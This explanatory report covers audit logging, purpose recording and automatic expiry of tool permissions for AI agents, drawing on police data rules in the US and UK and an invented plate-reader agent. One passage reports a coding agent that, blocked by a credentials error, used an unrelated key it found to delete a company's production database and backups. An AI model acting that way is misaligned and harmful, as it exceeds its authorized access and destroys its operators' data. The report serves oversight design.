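# Audit logging and automatic expiry of tool permissions granted to AI agents

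## How AI agents are given access to tools

Audit logging and automatic expiry are two controls on the permissions that organizations give to AI agents. An AI agent is software built on a language model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools such as a database search or a payment. The audit log records which permissions the agent held, who gave them and why, and what the agent did with them. Expiry ends a permission automatically at a time fixed in advance. Both controls existed before AI agents. Police agencies, for example, have long had to record why an officer searched a sensitive database, delete the data after a set period and have a named person check the searches. Such routines are an awkward fit for agents because an agent that has finished its task doesn't hand back its access as a departing employee hands back a badge, but keeps it until a timer or a person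 ends it.

### Agents, tools and tool calls

A language model on its own produces text. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists what an agent has besides the model: external tools, external data sources, memory and a way of planning. An agent can run without continuous human intervention, and some agents create sub-agents to do parts of the job.

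A tool is any outside function that an agent can call, and a tool call is one use of it. The developer gives the model a description of each tool and the inputs it needs. The model writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in the inputs. A separate program, the host, carries out the request and passes the result back to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts both reading and writing data as tool calls, so the term covers a harmless lookup as well as a bank transfer. The paper, which reviews 89 sources, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for just one connection standard, the Model Context Protocol.

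To use a database, the model writes a request, which other software either sends or refuses. Because the model has no direct access, an organization can put a check between the model and the database that does not depend on the model's judgement.

### Four ways to hold access

The host has to give the tool proof that the call is authorized. Organizations supply that proof in four main ways, and their choice affects what the agent can access and whose name appears in the log.

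The quickest way to give an agent access to tools is to let it sign in as the person who launched it. The agent can then do whatever that person can do, even if the task doesn't require it. *Back to the Future*, a blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this practice as common and warns that it leaves gaps in accountability. The log records both the person's actions and the agent's under the person's name.

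A shared service account is a software account that several programs use to sign in. An agent using one does not impersonate anyone, but the account's permissions have to cover the needs of every program, so each tends to get more access than it needs. The log also shows only which account was used, not which agent used it.

Agents can also get access through a long-lived key, a secret string that a program sends with each request. Anyone who has the string can use it. Developers often leave keys in plain text in configuration files and logs, as the NIST post notes, and agents look for ways around obstacles. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles* reports that in April 2026 a coding agent at a company named PocketOS ran into a credentials error in a test environment, found a key unrelated to its task, and used it to delete the company's production database and backups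 in nine seconds. Keys also stay active after the purpose they were issued for has ended. In ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, an executive at the software vendor JumpCloud says this usually happens when a team tries out an agent with an existing key, the trial becomes part of daily business, and nobody deactivates the original credential.

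The fourth arrangement gives the agent its own identity and a short-lived token for the task. A token is a digital credential that the agent presents to a tool to show that it holds a grant, which is a recorded decision that the agent may use certain tools for a stated purpose and time. If the token is stolen, the thief can use it only until it expires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want developers to give every agent its own keys or certificates. The SPIFFE standard already defines how running programs receive cryptographic identities, and the OAuth 2.0 standard governs how a server issues tokens and what they permit.

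Organizations routinely use all of these arrangements, often side by side. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Of the organizations, 52% used an identity belonging to the application or workload, 43% a shared service account, 36% a dedicated identity for the agent and 31% a human user's identity. Among respondents, 68% could not very clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's, and a third did not know how often their agents' credentials changed. The SANS Institute (2026), a security training body, found that 92% of organizations do not replace software and machine credentials every 90 days.

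### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is asking. Authorization determines what the asker may do. An invented example shows the two at work.

Agent R-17 is a records agent at a police department. A detective investigating a burglary, case 26-0412, wants to trace a car that a witness saw leaving the scene. The department gives R-17 read access to a plate-reader database, which stores the licence plates recorded by a network of cameras as vehicles pass. Several police agencies can search this database. R-17's access runs from 09:00 to 13:00 on one day and allows at most 40 searches.

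When R-17 sends a search at 10:15, the database first authenticates the request by checking R-17's credentials. It then checks that the request meets the terms of the grant, which require it to be read-only, within the permitted hours and search limit, and for case 26-0412. A search at 13:05 passes authentication but fails the second check because it is outside the permitted hours. A forty-first search at 11:00 also fails the second check because it exceeds the limit.

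Neither check catches a search that the permission allows but that has nothing to do with the burglary. Surapani and colleagues point out that ordinary token permissions name an operation, such as reading files, but not the purpose of the task. At 10:20, R-17 could look up the plate of the detective's former partner under the right case number, and the database would return the record. The misuse would probably go unnoticed unless a reason for the search was recorded and a person later compared the two.

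The check can also fail because it tests the agent's permissions but not those of the person making the request. In a scenario from Australian Signals Directorate guidance, a company gives a software-update agent broad write access to its files. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem. A system that checks permissions only at start-up may also keep allowing actions that are no longer permitted. The same guidance advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which seems to rule out searching records of where people have driven.

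Official guidance on these questions is unfinished in the United States. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, treat identification, authorization, delegation and logging as separate problems and ask industry for answers to each. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gives its status as soliciting comments. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page uses where the paper has AI.)

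### The life of one grant

In the morning, the detective requests access to the plate database for agent R-17. The system records who asked, when, for which agent and tool, and how long the access would last. It should keep this record even if the request is refused, since a run of refused requests may deserve attention.

The next step is to record the reason for the grant, such as a burglary, its case number, and a car that a witness saw. A department can make this step optional or require it before the process continues. Under the Code of Virginia, officers must enter all the information that the audit trail needs before they can query plate-reader data.

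A sergeant then decides what to allow. For example, the detective might ask for the whole day and be given four hours and 40 searches. The record has to show both the requested and the granted terms, the sergeant's name, and the time of the decision. If software decides under a standing rule, the record should identify the rule and the person responsible for it.

After the decision, a server issues the token. The log should hold an identifier for the token, the grant it belongs to and its start and end times, but never the token itself, because anyone who could read the log could then use the token. If R-17 passes part of the work to a second agent, the log must show that too. The sequence from the responsible person through each agent to the tool is called the delegation chain. The Australian Signals Directorate would forbid agents from starting unapproved delegation without an explicit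 expiry timer and a recorded chain of grants.

Once the agent has access, each search it makes gets its own log entry. Virginia State Police's *ALPR Auditing Guidelines* (2025) list the date and time, the plate or other search term, the case number and the username, among other items. When an agent runs the search, the username is useful only if it distinguishes the agent, R-17, from the detective. Refused searches belong in the log too.

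The grant expires at 13:00. The log entry should give the time and show that the grant expired on schedule, because a grant can also be revoked, which is a deliberate act and raises the question of who revoked it and why. If the detective had found the car at 11:00, for example, the sergeant could have revoked the access then.

When the permission expires, R-17 can't run new searches, but the results of earlier ones aren't deleted. R-17 may have copied plate records into a working file, a summary or its memory. The purge deletes this data when its retention period ends or it is no longer needed for its purpose, and records what kind of data was deleted, when and under which rule, without repeating the content.

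The last step is supervisor review, in which an accountable person other than the user compares the searches with the case and records a name, a date and an outcome. The reviewer needs the earlier records intact, including those of agents no longer in service. Surapani and colleagues recommend that organizations mark an agent's identity as registered, active, suspended or retired, so that they can withdraw its access without deleting its history.

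### Three clocks

This sequence involves three time limits that people often confuse: how long the permission lasts, how long the data is kept, and how long the log is kept. The Code of Virginia sets the last two, requiring plate data to be deleted after 21 days and audit-trail data after two years. The difference is deliberate, as Falls Church News-Press (2026) explains, so that the record of who searched for a plate remains after the plate record is deleted. If R-17 worked in Virginia, its time limits would be as follows.

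| Clock | What it limits | When it starts | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | R-17's access to the database | 09:00 on the day of the grant | 13:00 the same day |
| Data | The plate records in the database | When a camera captures the plate | After 21 days |
| Log | The record of R-17's searches | When the system records the search | After two years |

For example, R-17 might search for a plate that a camera captured 20 days earlier. R-17's access ends that afternoon, and the database deletes the plate record a day later. A supervisor who opens the log the following month can see that R-17 searched for the plate but can no longer look up the sighting, so the log entry has to make sense without the deleted record.

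Setting all three time limits to the same length causes problems. A department that keeps plate data for as long as the log builds a two-year record of where people drove, while one that deletes the log along with the data destroys the evidence of misuse after three weeks.

An access token rarely expires just when the agent finishes its task. R-17 might find the car at 10:20 and still have valid access for another two hours and forty minutes.

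### How often access outlasts the work

R-17 loses its access at 13:00, but a survey published on 29 September 2026 suggests that many real agents have no such cut-off. Delinea (2026), a company that sells access controls for people, machines and AI agents, surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders and, separately, 2,250 employees outside IT. All worked at organizations that use AI and have at least 500 employees, in the UK, the US, Germany, Australia, Singapore, the UAE, France and India. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, 42% of the IT and security leaders said their employer had "no automatic way to remove AI access when a session ended".

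This finding is narrower than it may sound, because access can still end without an automatic cut-off. Some organizations revoke it on a schedule, some leave credentials active until an audit, and others rely on employees to disconnect the tool. Delinea also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells products to organizations like the 42%, and the answers are respondents' own accounts of their organizations. The sample excludes small organizations, including many police departments.

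Still, the result fits with what others report. Among Baron's respondents, 49% said they revoke active session tokens to limit an agent's access, 21% had manual intervention only and 7% had no clear way to revoke access. Most organizations, it seems, can cut an agent off once somebody decides to. Access that ends without anyone deciding is harder to find. In an earlier and separate survey of more than 2,000 IT decision-makers, which Delinea (2026) published in March, 59% said they lacked viable alternatives to standing privileged access, the kind that is always on. (That release contains a 42% of its own, for the share who named AI expansion as a top cause of growing risk from non-human accounts.)

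According to Clubic's report on the September survey, agents work with the rights of the person who launched them in half of cases. Of the IT respondents, 34% said the latest AI access in their organization came from a business team without oversight or from an employee without formal approval. Nearly all the organizations require a named individual to approve at least some sensitive uses, but only 36% of the IT leaders told Delinea that they could always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data back to the person who authorized it.

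## What police rules require of data access

For decades, American police agencies have had to record who received sensitive information and why, a record that many organizations in Delinea's survey lack for their AI tools. Two federal rules set out how police must do this. A Justice Department regulation, Part 23 of title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations (28 CFR Part 23), covers shared databases of criminal intelligence, and an FBI security policy covers anyone who uses the bureau's records. Some states, including Minnesota, have added laws on license-plate readers. The main check under Part 23 applies when information enters a database, while the FBI policy's main check applies to the user's account and the Minnesota law's applies to each search.

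### Who must follow the intelligence rule

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Criminal Intelligence Systems Operating Policies* (2009) apply only to criminal intelligence systems that operate with support from the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968, which funds state and local policing. The Attorney General can waive any requirement for a particular system if there is a clear and convincing showing that the waiver would improve the handling of information without violating anyone's rights.

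The regulation calls the unit that runs such a system a "project". It might be a gang unit inside one department or a regional centre that serves several states.

Under the rule, criminal intelligence means only information that someone has evaluated and found relevant to a person or organization police reasonably suspect of criminal activity. The National Criminal Intelligence Resource Center (NCIRC), which offers training on the rule, excludes case files, arrest blotters, field interview cards and tips from this definition in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. NCIRC's *1993 Revision and Commentary* (1993) also excludes criminal history records and fingerprint systems.

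By that definition, the plate database that R-17 searches is not a criminal intelligence system. Its cameras record every car that passes, and nobody has assessed whether police suspect the drivers of anything. But if the detective adds the burglar's car to a shared file on a burglary ring, and that file has the federal support, Part 23 would govern the entry. Part 23 does not apply to the plate searches themselves, though R-17's department could use it as a model for them.

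The Justice Department last revised the text in September 1993. It proposed amendments in July 2008, in the Office of Justice Programs' *Criminal Intelligence Systems Operating Policies* (2008), but they seem never to have taken effect. CustomsMobile's *Criminal Intelligence Systems Operating Policies*, a private mirror of the federal regulations last checked on 20 June 2026, still lists the 1993 rule as the part's source, and NCIRC still teaches the duties in the 2009 edition.

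### From entry to purge

Clause (a) of the operating principles in section 23.20 allows a project to collect and keep intelligence about a person only if there is reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in crime and the information is relevant to that crime. Clause (c) defines reasonable suspicion as enough facts to give a trained officer, investigator or employee a basis to believe there is "a reasonable possibility" of involvement in a definable criminal activity. This standard is lower than the probable cause police need for an arrest. According to NCIRC, being on parole or on a sex offender register is not enough by itself to meet it.

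In a system that several agencies share, the project must check that the supporting facts exist, either by examining the information itself or by delegating the job to a properly trained agency that it can inspect and audit. NCIRC's *System Data Fields to Assist in Complying With 28 CFR Part 23* suggests that the submission form include a statement of compliance, which could be as little as a yes/no field. Because a ticked box proves little, clause (n) requires the submitting agency to keep files that document each submission and to open them to the project's auditors.

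Two further clauses restrict what information may be entered. Clause (b) excludes information about political, religious or social views and associations unless it relates directly to the suspected crime. Clause (d) excludes anything police obtained illegally.

Clause (e) requires anyone receiving information to have both a need to know and a right to know. The Code of Federal Regulations leaves each project to define the two terms in writing. In ordinary police usage, the right to know comes from a person's office and legal authority, and the need to know comes from their current work. A burglary detective has a right to know what is in the system but no need to know about a neighbour unconnected to the case. NCIRC lists searches out of curiosity among the common mistakes. The token that R-17 carries can express the right to know, since it names the database and the permitted operation.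 But as Surapani and colleagues observed of ordinary token permissions, it cannot express the purpose of the task, on which the need to know depends.

Clause (f) requires recipients to handle the information under rules consistent with the project's own. As an exception, a project can give an assessment to any government official or other individual when necessary to avoid imminent danger to life or property.

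Clause (g) requires a project to record each release of information outside the project, including who received it, why it was released and the date. This duty does not cover an analyst who browses the database from inside the project, although the same clause requires audit trails to guard against unauthorized access. NCIRC adds that a project can keep the record by hand. That may work when officers telephone with requests, but R-17 could use up its 40 searches within minutes and pass on every result.

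The project must also label information with its sensitivity, the submitting agency and the level of confidence. Confidence covers both the reliability of the source and the likely accuracy of the content. NCIRC gives a scale for each, and a record with the lowest rating on both does not qualify for entry.

Clause (h) requires a project to review information periodically and destroy whatever is misleading, obsolete or otherwise unreliable. It also limits each record's retention period to five years, and before that period ends someone must confirm that the record still meets the conditions for entry. Anything the project keeps after a review must carry the reviewer's name, the date and an explanation of the decision.

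A record can be kept for up to five years at a time. If the submitting agency finds that the person is still under reasonable suspicion of current criminal activity, the record can be kept for up to five more years, and the clause does not cap the number of renewals. A new address or physical description is not enough to justify a renewal. NCIRC recommends that the system calculate the purge date and delete the record automatically if nobody has validated it by then, "in order to avoid human error". Without automatic deletion, the record of someone who is no longer a suspect can stay in the database because a reviewer was too busy to remove it.

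Once a project has recorded a gang, it can record members because they belong to the gang, without separate suspicion of each person. NCIRC explains that if the gang's record lapses, the project must purge those members' records or establish suspicion for each of them. Similarly, a second agent working under R-17's grant depends on it for access, so that access should also end when the grant ends at 13:00.

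Clause (h) also requires projects to tell recipient agencies about errors and corrections. Projects need the record of releases to do this, because it shows who the recipients are. If R-17 misreads a plate and sends the wrong car's movements to two detectives, the department needs that record to find both of them.

Section 23.30 requires the head of the agency, or someone with policy-making authority to whom the head has expressly delegated control, to certify in writing that he or she takes full responsibility for the information in the system and what happens to it.

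### What the FBI requires of accounts and logs

The FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* (2024) applies to far more people than Part 23 does. Every person and organization with access to criminal justice information must comply, including contractors and private companies. This information is data that the FBI's CJIS division provides, such as fingerprints, criminal histories and records of wanted people.

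The plate records that R-17 searches come from local cameras rather than the FBI, so their source alone does not bring them under the policy. That changes if R-17 then checks the driver against the FBI's files. According to an audit guide from the Texas Department of Public Safety, FBI data that an agency copies into its own records system remains subject to the policy and to the audit. If R-17 pasted a criminal history from those files into a case summary, the summary would therefore fall under the FBI's rules.

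An audit record must include the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or other entities associated with it. The FBI wants the log to include unsuccessful attempts as well as successful ones, including attempts to read, change or destroy the log itself. The log should contain only as much personal information as its purpose requires.

For searches of the Interstate Identification Index, the FBI's index of criminal histories, the log must also identify the operator, the requestor, the agency authorized to receive the record and any secondary recipient. The operator and requestor can be different people, as in the policy's example of a sheriff's office where dispatchers run searches at deputies' request. Similarly, the agent R-17 would be the operator and the detective the requestor, so the log would have to name both.

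The list of required contents does not include a justification, the recorded reason for a grant or a single use of it. Searches of the index carry a purpose code, which gives a general category. Users must also provide a reason whenever a system manager or administrator asks for one, which presumes that they will still be there and will remember. A detective might well remember a search from last month, but an agent that has closed its session may have only the log and its saved files to consult.

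The FBI attaches deadlines to most of these duties.

| Situation | What the agency must do | How soon or how often |
|---|---|---|
| A user poses a direct threat to the data | Disable the account | Within 30 minutes of discovery |
| Audit logging fails | Alert the responsible staff; restart the logging and verify it | Alert within one hour |
| A user leaves or transfers, or the need to know changes | Notify the account managers | Within one day |
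| An account is temporary or for an emergency | Remove it automatically | Within 72 hours |
| An account has expired, has no user, violates policy or has been inactive for 90 days | Disable it | Within one week |
| Audit records accumulate | Review them for inappropriate or unusual activity | Weekly |
| Accounts and privileges remain in use | Check compliance and continuing need | At least annually |
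| Audit records grow old | Keep them | At least one year |

The retention rule sets a minimum of one year "or until" the agency no longer needs the records, which an agency might read as permission to delete them sooner. Virginia's two-year period for plate-reader audit trails is less ambiguous.

These periods suit employees, whose need for access changes over months, better than an agent that needs access for one morning. If the department opens a temporary account for R-17 at 09:00 and counts the 72 hours from then, the account could outlast the four-hour grant by 68 hours and still comply. The FBI mentions time of day and day of the week as restrictions an agency can place on access, so the policy would allow a cut-off at 13:00, but the department would have to choose to set it.

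Since October 2024, agencies have faced sanctions for breaking requirements that predate the FBI's recent rewrite of the policy, or new requirements marked Priority 1. The duties in the table fall into these two groups. New requirements of lower priority have a grace period, which the FBI calls a zero cycle, until 30 September 2027.

### Which version auditors use

The FBI released version 6.1 of the policy in late June 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin 2026-ISRS-001* (2026) lists the approved changes, none of which alters the account deadlines, the contents of audit records, the weekly review or the one-year retention period. Many of the changes correct wording and cross-references. Texas DPS says the new version strengthens requirements for privileged accounts and session locking, but those changes do not appear in California's list. An agency that relies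 on either state's summary should compare the old and new versions of the policy itself.

Auditors do not all use the newest version. The FBI's own audits against version 6.0 were due to begin on 1 October 2025, according to the California Department of Justice (2025). Texas audits its agencies against version 5.9.5 until 31 March 2027 and advises them to start preparing for version 6.0 in the meantime, according to Texas DPS's *CJIS Policy & Documents* (2024). The timing depends on the state body that administers access to the FBI's systems, according to OpenFox, which sells software to police. R-17's department would therefore need to check with its state which version is in force.

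### Plate readers and the reason for each search

Part 23's main safeguard, requiring reasonable suspicion before information is recorded, would not work for a plate-reader network. The cameras record cars before police can assess suspicion, so most of the records concern people nobody suspects of anything. Each record typically contains a plate number, a time, a place and a photograph. A legislature that wants police to have a reason for using these records must require one when they search the database.

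Flock Safety is a major supplier of these networks in the United States. It provides the cameras and the software that stores and searches the records. Its customers include businesses and neighbourhood associations as well as police, and an agency can let other agencies search its cameras. An officer's single search may therefore cover records from many places where that officer has never worked.

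Minnesota's plate-reader law, section 13.824 of the Minnesota Statutes, requires officers to have written authorization from the head of the agency or a designee before they search the data. Each access must be based on reasonable suspicion that the data are pertinent to an active criminal investigation. The officer must also record the factual basis for the access and any associated case number, complaint or incident.

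The factual basis is the hardest requirement to meet. R-17's entry would have to state that a witness saw this car leaving the scene of the burglary, or give some other fact that connects the plate to the case, rather than just cite "case 26-0412". If R-17 looked up the detective's former partner under the same case number, the record would contain either no such fact or a false one. The search would still run unless someone had programmed the database to assess the entry, but a supervisor would at least have a specific statement to check against the case file.

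Minnesota also requires the agency to destroy license plate data within 60 days, unless the data relate to an active criminal investigation, and to record every query and response in an audit trail. The agency needs both the rule on searches and the rule on deletion, because even a well-documented search can reconstruct years of someone's driving if the data are never deleted.

### Software that acts for an officer

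Part 23, which dates from 1993, does not mention AI agents. Neither do the FBI's audit controls or California's list of the changes in version 6.1. The FBI's rule on least privilege comes closest. It limits users to the access a task requires and extends this limit to "processes acting on behalf of users". An agent such as R-17 is plainly such a process, so where the policy applies, the department must limit R-17's access to what the task needs. The guidance on audit records also mentions process identifiers alongside user identifiers.

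Other parts of the policy do not cover software. According to the California Department of Justice, the training rules in version 6.1 define a general user as "a user, but not a process". A warning banner about monitoring and penalties appears only where a human logs in. This makes sense, because a banner would not deter R-17, but the department therefore needs technical limits where the FBI relies partly on an officer's training and fear of punishment.

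The logout rule is a less obvious weakness. The policy requires users to log out when they finish a work period, and the system must then end the session. According to the FBI's guidance, this ends all its processes except those that the user specifically created to continue afterwards. An agent that a detective leaves running to finish a job falls within that exception, so it can keep searching after the detective has logged out as required.

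Part 23 depends even more on people, because it ties the judgement of reasonable suspicion to a trained officer, investigator or employee. An agent could gather the facts and might summarize them well, but the regulation gives no basis for treating the agent's conclusion as the determination. The safer reading is that a trained person must make the decision and be named in the record as having made it.

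A single inquiry can search criminal intelligence alongside ordinary police databases, and the project must make clear to users which is which. NCIRC suggests separate windows, different colours or written labels, all of which rely on someone looking at a screen. An agent that receives everything as text and merges it into one summary could lose the distinction before a detective sees the result. Its tools would need to attach the label to each item as data, and the department would need to test whether the labels still appear in the summary.

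An officer who searches out of curiosity can lose access, and the FBI warns of criminal penalties for improper use. Nobody can discipline R-17 in a comparable way, so responsibility has to rest with the detective who requested the search, the sergeant who approved the grant or whoever configured the agent. The log has to show what each of them did.

### Carrying the duties over to agents

The five-year limit governs how long a project can keep information without validating it, not how long anyone may use a tool. A department could easily misapply it as the term of a grant, which would give R-17 five years of access for one burglary. The useful part is the procedure, which sets a fixed end date, requires deletion if nobody acts, and requires a named person to state a reason for every renewal. Under the same procedure, R-17's access would end at 13:00 unless the sergeant recorded a new decision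 to extend it.

The table adapts each duty to R-17's grant. The measures in the right-hand column are design proposals, because neither federal rule requires them for AI agents.

| Duty in the police rules | Source | Equivalent for R-17's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Establish reasonable suspicion before entering a record | Code of Federal Regulations | A trained person decides whether R-17's findings justify an entry in a shared intelligence file |
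| Record the factual basis for each search | Minnesota Statutes | R-17 supplies the fact that links each plate to case 26-0412, and the database refuses a search without one |
| Confirm the right to know and the need to know | Code of Federal Regulations | The token limits R-17 to the plate database; the grant names the case and the task |
| Record who received information, why and when | Code of Federal Regulations | The log covers every result that R-17 passes to a person, a file or another agent |
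| Identify both the operator and the requestor | FBI | The log names R-17, the detective and everyone else in the delegation chain |
| Validate or purge a record before its period ends | Code of Federal Regulations | Plate records have a purge date, including the copies in R-17's files and memory; the grant has a separate expiry at 13:00 |
| Record the reviewer, date and explanation for anything kept | Code of Federal Regulations | The sergeant records the same details to extend the grant or keep data past its purge date |
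| Notify recipients of corrections | Code of Federal Regulations | The department traces and corrects every summary that used a mistaken result |
| Review audit records weekly | FBI | A supervisor reviews the searches soon after 13:00, and software flags unusual ones while R-17 is still working |
| Keep audit records for at least one year | FBI | The log survives after the token expires and the department retires R-17 |
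| Disable accounts that have expired or have no user | FBI | The token stops working at 13:00, and R-17's identity cannot remain active without a responsible person |
| Have an official accept responsibility in writing | Code of Federal Regulations | A named official answers for the department's use of agents, and the sergeant for this grant |

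## Recording the reason for access

Minnesota requires officers to record the fact that connects a license plate to a case, while the FBI's list of required log contents does not include a reason. The UK used to require police to log a justification whenever they consulted or shared personal data, but Parliament ended that duty in August 2025, largely because ministers thought that anyone misusing the data would lie about their reason. That objection is weaker when the reason takes a form that a supervisor can check against other records, rather than one the supervisor has to take on trust.

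### Four ways to write a reason

The simplest way to record a reason is in a free-text box. A detective searching for a car can type that a witness saw it leave a burglary, and a supervisor can compare this with the witness statement. But the detective can also type just "investigation", which is too vague to check. Software can find particular words in the entries, but someone has to read each entry to judge whether the reason fits the search.

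A fixed list of purposes, like the codes the FBI requires for criminal-history searches, makes entries uniform, so a reviewer can count them and notice that a department with two missing-person cases ran 300 missing-person searches. But a purpose code doesn't explain why an officer looked up a particular plate.

With a case number, the reviewer can use evidence outside the log to check whether the case exists, whether it was open at the time and whether the searcher was working on it. But the number does not show that the plate is connected to the case. If R-17 looks up the plate of the detective's former partner under case 26-0412, all three checks succeed.

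Flock's logs of license plate searches keep the reason and the case number in separate fields, according to Have I Been Flocked?'s public guide, *How to Request Audit Logs*. An agency's log of its own searches also shows the officer's name and the plate. In the log of searches that other agencies ran on its cameras, asterisks replace both. The agency that owns the cameras can see that an outside officer wrote "burglary" but not whose car the officer was looking for. Flock also advises agencies to consider redacting reasons and case numbers before they release logs to the public.

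The fourth form is a purpose that software can read and compare with each tool call. *Intent, Not Just Permissions*, a post by Auth0, which sells authorization software, describes one design. When a user asks an agent to schedule a meeting, for example, the application creates a task and writes three short records. These name the agent, the user who started the task and the only tool the task needs, one that creates calendar events. Before each tool call, the authorization service looks for a chain of records linking the agent to the task and the task to the tool. If the agent tries to send a Slack message, the authorization service finds no chain and refuses the call, even if the agent may use Slack for other work. The application deletes the records when the task ends.

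For R-17, the purpose would have to describe the data as well as name the tool, because R-17 uses the same search tool for the burglar's car and the former partner's. Auth0 suggests limiting some grants to a particular resource, such as one Slack channel, and a police department could do the same with plates. If the witness remembered only that the plate began with 7KD4, the database could refuse any search under case 26-0412 for a plate that begins differently. It would also refuse a search the detective needed, for example if the burglar had switched plates.

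| Form | R-17's entry | What a reviewer can check | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | "Witness saw this car leave the burglary" | Whether the case file supports the statement | Vague entries, and false ones that nobody reads |
| Fixed list | "Burglary" | How often each officer or agent gives each purpose | Any search under a plausible heading |
| Case number | 26-0412 | Whether the case exists, was open and belongs to the detective | An unrelated plate under a real case |
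| Machine-readable purpose | Case 26-0412, plates beginning 7KD4, 09:00 to 13:00 | Whether every search stayed within the limits, without reading each one | Any search within limits that someone set too wide or based on a false statement |

### The European duty and its British repeal

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive sets data protection rules for police and other criminal justice bodies. Article 25 requires automated systems to log the collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure, combination and erasure of personal data. Logs of consultation and disclosure must also "make it possible to establish the justification", along with the date, the time and, as far as possible, the people involved. The article does not specify how to record the justification. A sentence typed by the officer would meet the requirement, and arguably so would a case number that leads to the reason in another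 system.

The UK copied the duty almost word for word into section 62 of its Data Protection Act, in *Part 3 Law enforcement processing* (2018). Police forces had until May 2023 to adapt their older systems, and the government later extended the deadline to May 2026. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, said that police systems still "very rarely" captured the justification, according to Computer Weekly's *Reassessing UK law enforcement data adequacy*. The *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* became law on 19 June 2025, and two months later its section 82 removed the requirement to record a justification.

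The official notes to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* give two grounds for no longer requiring police to record why they accessed a record. Someone accessing records improperly is unlikely to give an honest reason, and it would be difficult to add a function to police systems to capture one. The government's *Data (Use and Access) Bill factsheet* (2024) adds that investigators rarely rely on typed reasons, and that dropping them would free up to 1.5 million police hours and save about £42.8 million a year.

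Those savings are hard to assess. Dividing the money by the hours gives about £28.50 an hour, which suggests that the money is the value of the officers' time rather than a separate benefit. Owen Sayers, a consultant who has helped design national police systems, told Computer Weekly that the published impact assessments did not support the claims. The savings are also hard to reconcile with Clement-Jones's account, because officers cannot have been spending 1.5 million hours a year entering reasons if few systems had anywhere to enter them. Some of the saving was presumably time that officers would have spent if their forces had complied.

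The argument about dishonesty had support from both main parties in the House of Lords. In Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2024), the Conservative Viscount Camrose said of officers with bad motives, "They would lie, of course, rendering the log pointless". Baroness Jones, the Labour minister, agreed, saying that the National Police Chiefs' Council did not expect the change to impede any investigation of unlawful access, and that the time, date and user's identity were far more effective in detecting misuse. Thomas Barrett, a data protection lawyer who has advised the Home Office, told Computer Weekly that a bad actor would enter something bland such as "routine checks".

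*What is logging?*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes a log as a record of the "who, what and when" of an action. British police must still log those details, but ICO's guide to the new law, *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), confirms that agencies no longer need to log why their staff accessed or disclosed information. Some agencies find even this reduced duty hard, and respondents to ICO's consultation on its new guidance cited limited funding, outdated systems and supplier constraints (ICO, 2025).

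### What a false reason is worth

Clement-Jones objected that the repeal departed from a core part of the EU directive, which he said would affect the UK's data adequacy, the status that lets personal data flow freely between the EU and the UK. He also argued that it removed evidence of whether someone had acted with malicious intent, and a deterrent, since having to give a reason makes people think before they share data. *Who must keep logs?*, from the regulator ICO, similarly suggests that telling users about logging may deter unwanted behaviour. Neither side in the debate offered a measurement of how much a reason field adds to that effect.

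The point about intent directly answers Camrose. Suppose an officer looks up a former partner and the log shows only a name, a plate and a time. Months later, the officer can say it was a typing error or that a colleague had asked for the search. If the officer had written "burglary, case 26-0412", an investigator could open the case file, find no trace of the car and confront the officer with a false statement made at the time. The lie would also suggest that the officer knew the search needed a reason.

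Recording a reason works only if the entry is specific enough to be proved false, which "routine checks" is not. Barrett's objection is therefore strong against a free-text box with no minimum content, but weak against a rule like Minnesota's. The British debate was largely about whether to require a typed reason at all.

Sayers argued that recording a legitimate purpose also protects police staff against claims of improper conduct. Forces investigated 1,630 cases of staff misusing data in the year to March 2023, according to Home Office figures cited by Computer Weekly. Rights & Security International's *Briefing on the Data (Use and Access) Bill* describes a well-known case in which an inquiry found seven Metropolitan Police officers guilty of gross misconduct for accessing the personal data of Sarah Everard, a murder victim.

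We can learn little from the repeal about whether recording reasons works. Most British systems never recorded them, so there was no long run of entries to evaluate.

### What officers wrote in Flock's reason field

Flock's search form makes police give a reason, which is recorded in the search logs. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* draws on logs that anonymous researchers obtained from the police department in Danville, Illinois, through a public records request. A nationwide search can leave an entry with each agency whose cameras it covers, so Danville's logs included searches by police around the country.

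The logs contained more than 4,000 statewide and nationwide lookups that local and state police had run for the federal government, as an informal favour to federal officers, or with a potential immigration focus. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations, had no formal contract with Flock. In the reason field, officers had written "immigration", "ICE", "illegal immigration", "ICE WARRANT" and "ICE+ERO" (ERO is the agency's deportation branch). Entries mentioning ICE went back to the Biden administration, but every entry that explicitly gave "immigration" as the reason was made after President Trump's inauguration.

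These officers did not hide what they were doing, probably because they saw nothing wrong with it. The British argument overlooks this case. A system for recording reasons has to deal with both secret wrongdoers and people who openly use data for a purpose that its owner never intended or that local law may forbid. The second group may well record their real reasons, and a log of only names and times would not have exposed the pattern.

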